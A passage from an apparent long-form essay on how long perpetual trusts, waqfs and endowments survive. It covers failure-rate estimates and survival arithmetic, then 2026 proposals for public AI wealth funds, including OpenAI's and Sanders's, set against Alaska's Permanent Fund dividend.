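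Congress closed this gap in 1986 with the generation-skipping transfer tax, which applies when wealth in a trust passes from one generation to the next. But it exempted the first $1 million that each person put into such a trust, and the exemption lasts for as long as the trust does. In 2026 the exempt amount is $15 million, or $30 million for a couple. If the government taxed $10 million at today's rate of 40 percent at three successive deaths, $2.16 million would remain, ignoring growth and the heirs' own exemptions. An exempt trust would keep all $10 million. Families can therefore avoid more tax in states that let trusts last longer.

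Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had dropped the rule against perpetuities before 1986, but few people had taken advantage of this. After 1986, perpetual trusts became a valuable product for banks and lawyers in those states to sell. Delaware changed its law in 1995 to avoid losing business, and Dukeminier and Krier counted at least 17 more jurisdictions that had done the same by 2003. They quote a Florida law professor who had heard that legislators there arrived at a limit of 360 years by multiplying the usual 90 by four. He thought the story might be untrue but was sure the number was arbitrary.

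Statistical evidence suggests that most founders of perpetual trusts cared more about saving tax than about controlling their distant descendants. *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff 2006) found that abolishing the rule against perpetuities brought a state more trust business only after the 1986 generation-skipping transfer tax. By 2003, states that had dropped the rule had gained about $100 billion more in trust assets than those that had kept it, according to a study that covered only federally regulated banks. South Dakota had more than $367 billion in trust assets by the end of 2020.

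Changes to the rule against perpetuities met little opposition. Dobris suggests in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* (2000) that people had become used to corporations, pension funds and foundations that last indefinitely. Modern trustees can also sell one investment and buy another, so a perpetual trust no longer keeps a particular farm off the market. Most of the burden also falls on people outside the state that changes its law.

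By 2023, according to Cronan, 12 states had no rule against perpetuities, only five kept the traditional version, and the rest had modified it. Since some of the modified versions allow trusts to last for centuries, a clear majority of states now permit perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. The limits vary widely:

| Place | Time limit for a new private trust |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | 125 years |
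| Washington State | 150 years |
| Nevada | 365 years |
| Arizona | 500 years, or none if someone alive at the start can at some point end the trust |
| Florida | 1,000 years (360 before 2022) |
| Wyoming | 1,000 years, except for land |
| South Dakota | None |

England's 125-year limit applies to trusts created since April 2010. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended that figure in 1998 because it was roughly the longest period lawyers could get under the old rule. They had long stretched that rule by tying a trust to the lives of all the living descendants of a monarch, one of whom would probably survive to a great age.

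The new American trusts are too young to show whether a private trust can last for centuries. Nearly all were created after 1986, so they have existed for at most about 40 years, less time than either Thellusson's or Burt's lasted. Congress could also make them less attractive by limiting their tax exemption. President Obama's budgets proposed ending it after 90 years, but Congress did not agree.

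### State constitutions that forbid perpetuities

Some of these trusts may also be illegal. North Carolina's 1776 constitution declared that "perpetuities and monopolies are contrary to the genius of a free state", and other states copied the ban. *Perpetuities and the Genius of a Free State* (2014) finds that at least a third of the men who wrote Texas's 1836 constitution probably knew North Carolina's wording, directly or indirectly. Arkansas and Oklahoma later used almost the same language as Texas.

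In 2014 nine state constitutions banned perpetuities, yet five of those states had laws allowing perpetual or very long trusts. Horowitz and Sitkoff, in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, argue that these laws are invalid. North Carolina's ban, the model for most of the others, came more than a century before the standard modern statement of the rule against perpetuities in 1886, so "perpetuity" in the ban may not simply mean a breach of that rule. They conclude from the history that the framers meant to prohibit entails and anything that worked like one. A perpetual trust does what an entail did with land, giving each generation an income for life and passing the capital on untouched. Horowitz and Sitkoff would still allow modest reforms that roughly match the old time limit.

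The best defense of perpetual trusts is that the trustees can sell the property. North Carolina's Court of Appeals relied on a similar point in 2010 when it upheld the state's perpetual trust law. It read the state constitution as banning unreasonable limits on the transfer of property, and found that the trustee's powers prevented such limits. The power to sell addresses the economic objection to entails, but not the political objection that they kept wealth and influence in the same families.

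In a 2018 opinion, the Arizona Attorney General concluded, by contrast, that both the 500-year period and the option of a perpetual trust were probably unconstitutional. Arizona's constitution says that no law may permit "any perpetuity or entailment", which is stricter than North Carolina's wording. But the Attorney General's opinions do not bind the courts, and the Arizona Legislature's *14-2901. Nonvested property interest* still includes both provisions.

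In 2002, supporters of perpetual trusts asked Nevada's voters to repeal the state's constitutional ban on them, and the voters refused by 60 percent to 40. The legislature later allowed trusts to last 365 years anyway, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are perpetual trusts unconstitutional (in five states)?* recounts. Arkansas, which also has a ban, adopted the same limit in 2023.

Horowitz and Sitkoff have the better reading of the history, but few people have a reason to take their argument to court. Beneficiaries who want the capital might sue, as might creditors who cannot reach it. Until someone does, a family that creates a 365-year trust in Nevada is relying on a law that a judge could strike down at any time during the trust's term.

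### Precise instructions and loose ones

Legal permission for a trust to last forever does not help if its instructions stop making sense. Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Weisbord call this the "dead hand paradox" in a law review article, arguing that the more closely founders try to control a trust, the less likely they are to get what they want. David Horton's 2023 review for Jotwell gives some of their examples. A founder may forbid the sale of shares in a company that later collapses. A trust may have to pay income to a sick beneficiary, who then has too much money to qualify for public health insurance.

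Pennell and Weisbord base this argument on legal reasoning and cases, not on data about how long different trusts lasted, but it fits the other evidence reasonably well. Franklin's rule about married apprentices became hard to follow within a few decades, and Ottoman waqf managers could not legally move money to better uses.

But a trust can survive the failure of one of its instructions. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to found a school for poor, white, fatherless boys. The school, which is still open, admitted its first Black students in 1968, after a long legal fight, and its first girls in 1984. At least for charities, precise terms seem more likely to be struck out than to end the institution, because cy-près and similar powers let courts remove a clause and keep the rest.

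Private trusts increasingly have a similar escape. Many states now allow "decanting", in which trustees with enough discretion move the assets of an old trust into a new one with different terms, usually without asking a court. This can free a family from a foolish restriction, but a founder who chooses a state because it allows perpetual trusts may also be choosing one where trustees can easily rewrite them.

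Loose instructions avoid these problems and let a board respond to changes such as a new disease, but they also make it easier for the board to drift from the founder's purpose toward fashion or its own members' interests. Mintz and Hagle cite a study of the governing documents of America's 50 largest private foundations, which found that boards had more freedom than many of them realized and that some had amended their founders' intentions.

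Founders may do best to fix some terms of a deed and leave others flexible. The Harbor Fund's deed could specify the beneficiaries and their share of the income while letting the trustees choose the investments. It could also say what should happen if the city merges with its neighbor, and require both a court's approval and a vote of residents before anyone changes the beneficiaries. Some Ottoman deeds did part of this by listing the changes a manager could make. The remaining danger is capture, because trustees who can choose any investment can favor their friends' companies. An AI trustee might follow a precise deed more faithfully than a person, but that would not help if the deed had become obsolete.

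### Should the dead bind the living?

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth but may not bind the next. He calculated that laws and public debts should expire after 19 years. *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Lechterman, 2023) applies the phrase to philanthropy, where a substantial portion of the money comes from gifts that keep paying out after the donor dies.

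The practical objection is that founders cannot foresee what later people will need. Open Casebook's *Marketability* points out that the site of the Empire State Building was once a farm, which its first private owner bought from the city in 1799 for $2,400. If he could have required the land to remain a farm forever, nobody could have built there. This objection is weaker for a trust that holds shares instead of land, although the trust's purpose can still become outdated.

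Another problem for family trusts is that the number of beneficiaries grows. If every descendant has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, one child will have 4,096 descendants in the twelfth generation, 360 years later. The trust would have to grow by about 2.3 percent a year, after inflation and payments, to keep each person's share the same. Jotwell lists the growing number of beneficiaries among the usual arguments against long trusts, along with inflexibility and the concentration of wealth in rich families. *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner 2010) reports that the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, called the movement toward perpetual trusts ill advised in 2010. The Institute proposed a simpler limit of about two generations.

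Some philosophers go further, such as Lam (2019), who argues that the dead have no right to control wealth at all. People do not think the dead should keep voting, and he finds no principled reason to treat their money differently. He considers the institutions that enforce the wishes of the dead morally illegitimate.

Defenders of dead-hand control can answer that people save and give more when they trust that others will respect their wishes. If courts ignored every will, the rich might spend more on themselves and leave less to hospitals. Living people also have a reason to keep promises to the dead, since they will want their own wishes kept after they die. These arguments support enforcing a founder's wishes for a while, but they are much weaker reasons for enforcing them after 300 years, because few donors would withhold a gift over what might happen then.

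Alexander (1985), in *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century*, describes a paradox in the right to dispose of property. If owners are free to attach any condition to a gift, the people who receive it are less free to use it as they like. The law cannot give every generation complete control, so it has to decide how long each generation's conditions can last.

A better argument for long commitments is that they can protect people not yet born, who cannot vote, sue or bargain, and whose share the living can easily spend. Advocates of perpetual foundations say that future generations may face worse problems than today's and will need money to deal with them. Julius Rosenwald, the Sears executive who ordered his own foundation to close within 25 years of his death, trusted later generations to produce their own donors. His view is reasonable if each generation is richer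 than the last and its wealth is widely shared, but it is much less reassuring for people who may have no wages or property to give from.

The objections to dead-hand control are therefore most persuasive against instructions that benefit nobody alive, such as Holdeen's order to save for 1,000 years, or that preserve one family's privileges. They are less persuasive against the Harbor Fund, which would pay living residents every year and restrain trustees and officials who might prefer to use the money for something else. Because of those payments, residents would have good reason to want the deed enforced long after they had forgotten who wrote it.

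## Estimating how often long-term commitments fail

Nevada lets a private trust run for up to 365 years. Its chance of lasting that long depends on its annual failure rate, which is the chance that a commitment in force at the start of a year ends during that year. At a rate of 0.5 percent, the trust would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting all 365 years. Several writers have proposed rates, mostly to help donors decide whether to give now or invest for later, and the highest is about 90 times the lowest.

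### The arithmetic of survival

If the annual failure rate is *r* and never changes, a commitment survives one year with probability 1 − *r*, two years with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. For small rates, the chance of surviving *t* years is very close to

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*)

where e is about 2.718. The average lifetime is 1/*r*. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, uses the same curve for the survival of humanity. The table applies it to three published rates.

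| Annual failure rate | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 95% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 4.6% | 22 years | 1% | About 1 in 100 quintillion |

Small differences in the annual failure rate matter much more over long periods. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 percent cuts a commitment's chance of lasting a century by about a third and its chance of lasting a millennium by 99 percent.

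The failure rate also depends on which of the four tests of survival is used, because purpose drift can end the Harbor Fund's checks while the fund itself continues to exist.

A constant rate is also a simplification. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then leveled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the study covered 324 states over five millennia and found a similar pattern in Europe and the Americas. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* instead links civilizations with "Type II survivorship", biologists' term for a risk of death that is the same at every age.

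### Where the published rates come from

The economist Philip Trammell proposed an annual failure rate of 0.5 percent for institutions that were meant to last. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, a 2020 interview, he describes taking a "cursory look" at foundations and similar bodies from the past thousand years, most of them founded in the past few hundred. Those with fairly clear values tended to last about 200 years before they drifted from those values or lost their property, which gives a rate of 1/200 per year. Medieval religious orders, for example, often began with strict vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later.

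Trammell called the figure "very tentative" and had not written up the list behind it. He also left out family trusts, which he thinks have done badly, because the charitable funds he had in mind would not resemble them. That is reasonable for a foundation, but if a fund pays cash to individuals, its living beneficiaries, like those of a family trust, may prefer to divide the capital, as Egypt's did in 1952.

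Michael Dickens, who writes about when donors should spend their money, cites Sandberg's estimate that nations also have a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year. Dickens treats this as rough support for Trammell's figure, but the match may be a coincidence, because a commitment can outlast a nation or fail while the nation survives. Bernice Pauahi Bishop's trust survived the end of the Hawaiian kingdom, for example, and England took its monasteries' land.

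Dickens also calculated a much lower annual rate, 0.05 percent, for nationwide expropriation, using stock market records for 23 countries between 1900 and 2018. Of these, only Russia and China expropriated investors nationwide, both after communist revolutions. Two events in 23 × 118 = 2,714 country-years give a rate of 0.07 percent, and weighting countries by the size of their stock markets lowers it to 0.05 percent.

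With only two events, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.27 percent, even if every country-year were an independent trial. The records also leave out Egypt and Turkey, where states took control of waqfs during the same century, and they begin long after the English and French seizures of church land. Dickens suggested doubling the rate to 0.1 percent to allow for governments that target particular owners, but suspected that figure was too high. For endowments it could easily be too low, because governments have often singled them out while leaving other property alone.

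The highest rate comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who cites an estimate that businesses and organizations have a 99 percent chance of dying within a century:

*r* = −ln(0.01) / 100 ≈ 4.6%

Companies are a poor comparison for endowments. Among more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009, many more ended through merger or acquisition than through liquidation. An acquired company's shareholders normally receive cash or new shares, so most of the value survives when the legal entity disappears.

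Dickens (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, tried to infer the rate from financial markets, but concluded that the method does not work and that more effort would not fix it. The method assumes that investors who expect to lose their money should demand a higher return. Dickens used investment returns and economic growth in 16 countries since 1870 to estimate a discount rate, the rate at which investors mark down future benefits for any reason, including the risk of loss. The median ranged from almost 4 percent to about −2 percent, depending on how much investors were assumed to dislike risk.

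### What the lost waqfs prove

Branwen used the 99 percent figure to argue against leaving money to grow for 12,000 years. A fund with a 1 percent chance of surviving each century would have a 1 in 10^240 chance of surviving all 120. Branwen thought history confirmed the point, since there must have been scores of thousands of waqfs, and very few survive or saw their endowments grow. Branwen knew of no endowed institution from the Greco-Roman world that still exists, and noted that most of India's Buddhist institutions had also disappeared. Branwen later added the example of Wellington Burt's estate, which shrank even though nobody seized it.

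Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, disputed this reading of the evidence, suggesting that many of the failed charities may never have been meant to be permanent. Branwen answered that they almost certainly were, because donors paid for masses to be said until the Second Coming and Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf. Branwen is right about waqfs and most chantries, which are the institutions that matter most here.

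They also disagreed about whether larger funds are at greater risk. Branwen argued that large fortunes attract people who want to seize them, as the English Church's land did. Trammell doubted that the danger clearly grows with wealth, and told 80,000 Hours that a rich fund could spend more on protecting itself. His interviewer suggested splitting a fund whenever it grew too big. But chantries were small and scattered, and Parliament still seized them all together under the act of 1547, so splitting a fund helps only if its parts are under different governments.

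Suppose the Harbor Fund divides its shares among three countries whose risks are unrelated, and each part has a 61 percent chance of lasting a century. The chance that at least one part survives is

1 − 0.39³ ≈ 94%

Splitting makes a total loss less likely, but the residents would still keep only 61 percent of the money on average.

Trammell's main objection was that waqfs did not close independently. He imagined waves of expropriation, perhaps from regional conquests, with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring each year. A waqf would then have a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If someone split a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs and a wave of expropriation ended them all, an observer might wrongly conclude that the survival rate was below one in a billion.

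An example with 1,000 waqfs shows how much this matters. Each has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in any year, and a historian looks for survivors after 1,000 years. If the waqfs fail independently, the historian should find about seven. The chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.0067)^1000 ≈ 0.1%

so an empty record would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher than 0.5 percent. If instead the waqfs fail only when a wave closes all of them, the chance of finding none is 99.3 percent. An empty record would then be exactly what the historian should expect at a rate of 0.5 percent, and it would be just as likely at 5 percent. A thousand waqfs with a shared fate are only one observation.

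Branwen replied that the waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments, and that correlation might widen the margin of error, "but the percentage is what it is". This is correct both as a description of the past and about the prospects of a single waqf. That waqf has the same 0.7 percent chance in both versions of the example, so knowing that every other waqf will fail on the same day doesn't help its founder.

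Trammell responded that many closures and no survivors do not imply a high annual closure rate, so a new waqf might still have a real chance of lasting a millennium. He is right that the rate cannot be determined from the number of lost waqfs, but his illustrative figure of 0.7 percent would hardly reassure someone promised an income forever.

Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how many independent waves there were. Kuran attributes the final losses to modernizing states that nationalized vast waqf properties. Egypt, Turkey and the French authorities in Algeria and Syria acted separately over more than a century, but they had similar motives and sometimes learned from one another. This looks like a handful of partly independent waves, far fewer than the number of waqfs.

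Many waqfs also failed on their own, before any state nationalized them. Murat Çizakça's finding that only a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century implies a rate of

*r* = −ln(0.2) / 100 ≈ 1.6%

The cash waqfs' failure rate of 1.6 percent is more than three times Trammell's figure and about a third of Branwen's. Since these funds had separate managers who made separate loans, their failures are much closer to independent evidence, and they support Branwen's pessimism over Trammell's tentative estimate. But cash waqfs were unusually fragile, so their rate is probably too high for well-run endowments of land or shares.

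### Counting only the survivors

Survivorship bias is the error of studying what lasted and ignoring what did not. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, notes in *The Data of Long Lived Institutions* that many of the world's oldest companies deal in alcohol. Selling alcohol might help a company last, or people might simply have founded a lot of breweries and inns.

For example, suppose that 10,000 breweries and 1,000 banks opened in 1700 and that 1 percent of each still exist. A list of survivors would contain 100 breweries and ten banks, so breweries would seem more likely to last even though both had the same survival rate. To calculate that rate, a researcher needs to know how many opened, and for most old institutions nobody recorded the number.

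Trammell's 0.5 percent has the same problem, because institutions that last for centuries are easier to find than those that closed after ten years. Some of his examples are also young. The Rockefeller Foundation, which he says has kept to its mission, dates only from 1913. Branwen points out that financial records have the same bias. The 7 percent annual return that investors often quote comes from stock markets that survived, and Branwen suggests that about 2 percent is more realistic for the twentieth century once countries such as Russia are included.

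Historians' choice of subjects can create the opposite bias, because they write more about catastrophes such as the Dissolution of the Monasteries than about a village almshouse that has paid its pensioners since 1620. A fair estimate would require a complete list of the commitments made at some date and a record of what happened to each one. The Istanbul waqf registers and the *Valor Ecclesiasticus* come close to such lists, but each covers a single country, so tracing its entries may show the effects of only one or two upheavals.

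### Why uncertainty raises the chance of very long survival

Extending these weak estimates over 12,000 years produces absurdly precise odds. Another participant in the online debate told Branwen that the premises could not support a number like 1 in 10^240, because the failure rate might fall almost to zero, for example under a stable world government run by patient immortals. Branwen answered that it was even easier to describe scenarios in which the risk rises sharply.

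Uncertainty about the rate does not cancel out, however. Suppose the Harbor Fund's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 percent. The average is 1.05 percent, but the fund's chance of survival is not what that average implies:

| | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| If the rate is 0.1% | 90.5% | 60.7% |
| If the rate is 2% | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| Equal chance of either | 52.0% | 30.3% |
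| If the rate is known to be 1.05% | 35.0% | 0.5% |

After 500 years, the fund with the uncertain failure rate is nearly 60 times as likely to still exist as one with a known annual rate of 1.05 percent. Almost all of its chance of lasting that long comes from the possibility that its rate is the low one. If the fund is still paying after 100 years, the probability that it has the low rate rises from 50 to 87 percent, and its expected failure rate for the next year falls to about 0.35 percent.

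The same process may help explain why the risk leveled off among Scheffer's older states. Fragile states disappear early, so the old ones are mostly those that were sturdy to begin with. This process cannot explain why the risk rose during the first two centuries.

Trammell uses this argument to defend long-term investing, since most of the expected value comes from cases in which the failure rate turns out to be low. But the 30 percent figure depends on the assumed even odds, and the calculation provides no evidence for them. If the low rate had a 5 percent chance of being correct, the chance of surviving 500 years would be about 3 percent.

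It also suits donors better than dependents. The uncertain fund lasts 525 years on average, but it has an even chance of failing within about 112. A philanthropist who wants to do the most good on average might accept that gamble. Residents who need the check to buy food would reasonably care more about the next few decades than about a small chance that the fund lasts a very long time.

### Counting upheavals instead of years

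An annual rate assumes that danger builds up with the calendar. Yet monasteries, waqfs and church lands often lasted for centuries and then disappeared within a few years, because the danger came from particular upheavals. If a commitment survives each upheaval with probability *p*, and the upheavals are independent, it survives three of them with probability

*p* × *p* × *p* = *p*³

With a *p* of 0.9, that is 73 percent. With 0.8 it is 51 percent, and with 0.5 it is 12.5 percent.

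The annual rate combines this probability with how often upheavals happen. If they arrive *u* times a year on average and cause all the failures, then

*r* = *u* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose there is one upheaval every 70 years and *p* is 0.65. The annual failure rate is 0.35 / 70, or 0.5 percent, the same as Trammell's estimate. Applying that rate to the next ten years would give the Harbor Fund a 95 percent chance of survival.

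Now suppose that AI brings three upheavals in those ten years. Wages disappear and the tax system with them, a new constitution follows, and then courts and ministries hand their decisions to AI systems. The fund's chance of surviving the decade is

0.65³ ≈ 27%

The fund is as strong as it was before. Its annual failure rate was accurate for a world with one upheaval every 70 years, but it is too low when three upheavals happen in ten years.

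Some dangers would not speed up in the same way. Human trustees might drift from a founder's purpose at their usual pace, and a decade gives them little time to do it. If these ordinary dangers have an annual rate of *b*, the chance of surviving *n* upheavals over *t* years is

e^(−*bt*) × *p*^*n*

In a rapid transition, the second part dominates. If institutions became very stable after the upheavals, a fund that survived them might last for a very long time.

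A commitment's chances of surviving successive upheavals are unlikely to be independent, so an estimate that assumes they are could be too high or too low. Surviving one upheaval suggests that a commitment has strong supporters or a sound design, which should improve its odds in the next. But an upheaval can also leave it weaker. French priests received salaries in place of land in 1789, and five years later they lost the salaries. Upheavals in quick succession may be more dangerous still, because they leave less time to restore a commitment. Bayezid II's return of waqf land, for example, might never have happened if another upheaval had followed within months.

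Past cases cannot supply a value for *p*. The overthrow in Hawaii spared the Bishop trust but not the Crown lands, so the probability depends on who owns the property and who wants it, as well as on the upheaval. It also depends on how survival is defined. English schools on fixed Tudor stipends survived if that means staying open, but largely failed if it means the stipends kept their purchasing power.

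It is also unclear what to count. France's clergy salaries survived at least six changes of regime between 1801 and 1905, which seems to give a *p* of 100 percent, but parliament then ended them by an ordinary vote. Even if the six changes had been independent trials, a true *p* of just 0.61 would produce six survivals in a row about 5 percent of the time. The changes were far from independent, because several of the regimes wanted the same thing from the clergy and all of them needed human taxpayers and soldiers.

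The cases are more useful for comparing commitments than for assigning a percentage to any of them. Queen Liliʻuokalani's case suggests that private title improved the odds of survival in 1893, but we can't tell from it whether they rose from 20 percent to 40 or from 60 to 90. A commitment with a 40 percent chance of surviving each upheaval would have a 6 percent chance of surviving three, compared with 73 percent for one with a 90 percent chance each time.

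## Public wealth funds proposed for the AI transition

Queen Liliʻuokalani kept her private estate but lost the Crown lands, which suggests that government property is easier to seize than private property when a regime changes. Most of the AI funds that companies and politicians proposed in 2026 would still make the government the owner of the shares. None of these funds exists yet, and only one has detailed terms.

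### Who controls the capital

At the bottom of Trammell and Ho's scale of control, citizens own nothing and live on philanthropy. Robot owners keep giving because each wants the others' cooperation and would lose it by stopping. A new bargain among the owners could end the payments, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

The next three options, in rising order of control, are a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and "universal basic capital", in which citizens own shares themselves. A state fund gives more control than a basic income because the state can vote on company decisions as a shareholder and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad.

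At the top of the scale, citizens would also have "kill switches" that let them redirect, shut down or destroy particular machines. If robots did all the work, people could use these switches much as workers now use strikes. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would carry immense risks.

They allow that more individual control may not always be better. A democratic state that votes a large block of shares might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders could. A state fund can also invest more cheaply and buy into private companies closed to small investors. People who receive only cash may save too little of it, because they grew up able to live on wages.

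The scale measures citizens' power while a scheme works as planned, but not how easily a government could change the scheme, which matters more for a commitment meant to last.

### OpenAI's fund and the White House

In April 2026 OpenAI published 13 pages of policy ideas, including a one-paragraph proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to finance it. OpenAI did not specify who would own or manage the fund, how much people would receive or who could change the terms. These omissions are understandable because OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory", but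 the missing details would decide whether the fund lasts.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been more specific elsewhere. Gardels notes that he once proposed taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund never sold any, its stake in a company after 20 years would be

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

His 2026 offer was much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. That is about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A fund that held the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value each year would give each person about $6 annually.

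Altman wants other AI developers to give 5 percent too, and Quartz (2026) names Anthropic, Google and Meta. There is no sign that they have agreed, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to make the offer. Nolan (2026) points out in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that giving away a small stake before a stock market listing costs fairly little and buys political goodwill. After the government took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, the commerce secretary urged technology executives to buy Intel's chips, as Patterson and Mallaby discuss in the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby suspects that Altman hopes for similar help. This is speculation, and a fund could be useful to the public even if OpenAI proposed it for selfish reasons. Whether the donors would influence the fund's terms matters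 more than their motives.

President Trump welcomed the general idea. On June 5, 2026, he told reporters that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, making it a partner in their success. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, his officials have considered using a sovereign wealth fund or putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Semafor reported that Altman imagined a hybrid of these accounts and Alaska's fund.

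The accounts would give children legal title to their investments, and they could generally withdraw the money starting in the year they turn 18. But the 2025 law limits the accounts to broad funds of American shares, so Congress would probably have to change it before the accounts could hold a stake in OpenAI. Adults would receive nothing, and people not yet born would depend on a future government to open accounts for them.

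The White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The same briefing mentions a £500 million AI fund that Britain launched in 2026. That fund exists to support British start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay citizens.

### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a much larger transfer in his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. The bill would make companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. It counts data centers, chips and robots as AI business. His office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

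The shares would go into a trust fund at the Treasury. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose company directors. The president would appoint commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with no more than four from one party. The president could remove them during their five-year terms only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance". In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the head of the federal consumer finance agency, so it might strike it down here too.

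Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus costs. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gives the senator's estimate of the first payments as about $1,000 per person. This matches the fund's expected size:

$7 trillion × 0.05 / 340 million ≈ $1,030

However, the estimate leaves nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also lists as uses. It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Sanders told reporters that the fund could not sell its shares and would pay people from the companies' dividends, but he admitted that many AI companies make no profit. Big American companies pay out little more than 1 percent of their market value in dividends each year. At 1 percent, the fund would have about $70 billion a year to spend, or roughly $200 per person. The commission could use its votes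 to demand higher dividends, but companies would then have less to invest.

The senator's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear the loss if their value fell. The government would not have paid for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose income.

The bill would probably face a long fight in court, because the companies or their shareholders could challenge the tax as unconstitutional. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, objects that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies, which could lead those companies to coordinate even though the bill forbids it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

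| Proposal | Owner | Manager | What people would receive | Who could change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Unspecified | Unspecified | Possibly a share of returns | Unspecified |
| Altman's 5 percent plan | A government fund | Undecided | Dividends like Alaska's | Probably Congress |
| AI shares in Trump Accounts | Individual children | Financial firms, under federal rules | Savings from about age 18 | Congress |
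| Sanders's fund | The Treasury | A seven-member commission | About $1,000 a year at first, by his estimate | Congress |

### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaska has spent half a century testing the model that Altman wants to copy. Spending the Permanent Fund's principal would require a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. The constitution sends the fund's income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law".

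The dividend therefore rests on an ordinary statute, which courts and politicians have changed since the beginning. The first version paid adults more for each year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against newcomers. Alaska switched to equal payments and sent each resident $1,000 that year.

The formula adds up the fund's net income for the past five years, takes 21 percent and assigns half of the result to dividends. If income averaged $4 billion a year, the total for dividends would be

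$20 billion × 0.21 × 0.5 = $2.1 billion

This comes to $3,500 for each of 600,000 recipients. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the check.

In 2016 the formula would have paid about $2,050, but Governor Bill Walker's veto reduced the dividend to $1,022. State Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, partly so that each legislature can decide how to spend its money. They argued that the 1976 amendment had created an exception for the fund's income, which would let the dividend formula operate automatically. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the exception covered only money going into the fund. Income from the fund still needed a yearly appropriation, which the governor could veto.

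The formula is still in the statute, but legislators now choose the dividend amount. Sanders's bill lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-time energy payment of $662), $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Fortune (2026) puts the 2026 dividend at $1,200 and the fund at $91 billion. The first dividend of $1,000 would be worth about $3,400 at today's prices, so the latest one buys roughly a third as much.

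The checks shrank despite strong political support for the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed spending the fund's income on government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but could not get the legislature to keep paying them. Alaskans wanted both the dividend and public services, but oil no longer paid for both, so full dividends would have meant deep cuts to schools and other services, or new taxes in a state with no income tax.

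Alaska's payments shrank without any change of regime. A national AI fund could face the same pressure sooner. If wages fell, income and payroll tax revenue would fall too, and the fund might become one of the few large sources of money left for defense, pensions and health care.

Congress could give an AI dividend stronger protection than Alaska's has. The federal government pays Social Security pensions under a standing appropriation, so the checks continue unless Congress acts to stop them. The federal constitution allows the same arrangement for a dividend, which Alaska's constitution rules out, but Sanders's bill requires Congress to approve the money every year. A standing appropriation would keep the dividend going if Congress did nothing, much as inaction has kept Germany's church payments going, but it would not give anyone a right to the money. The Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming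 v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits, even after paying into the system for years.

### Argentina's private pension accounts

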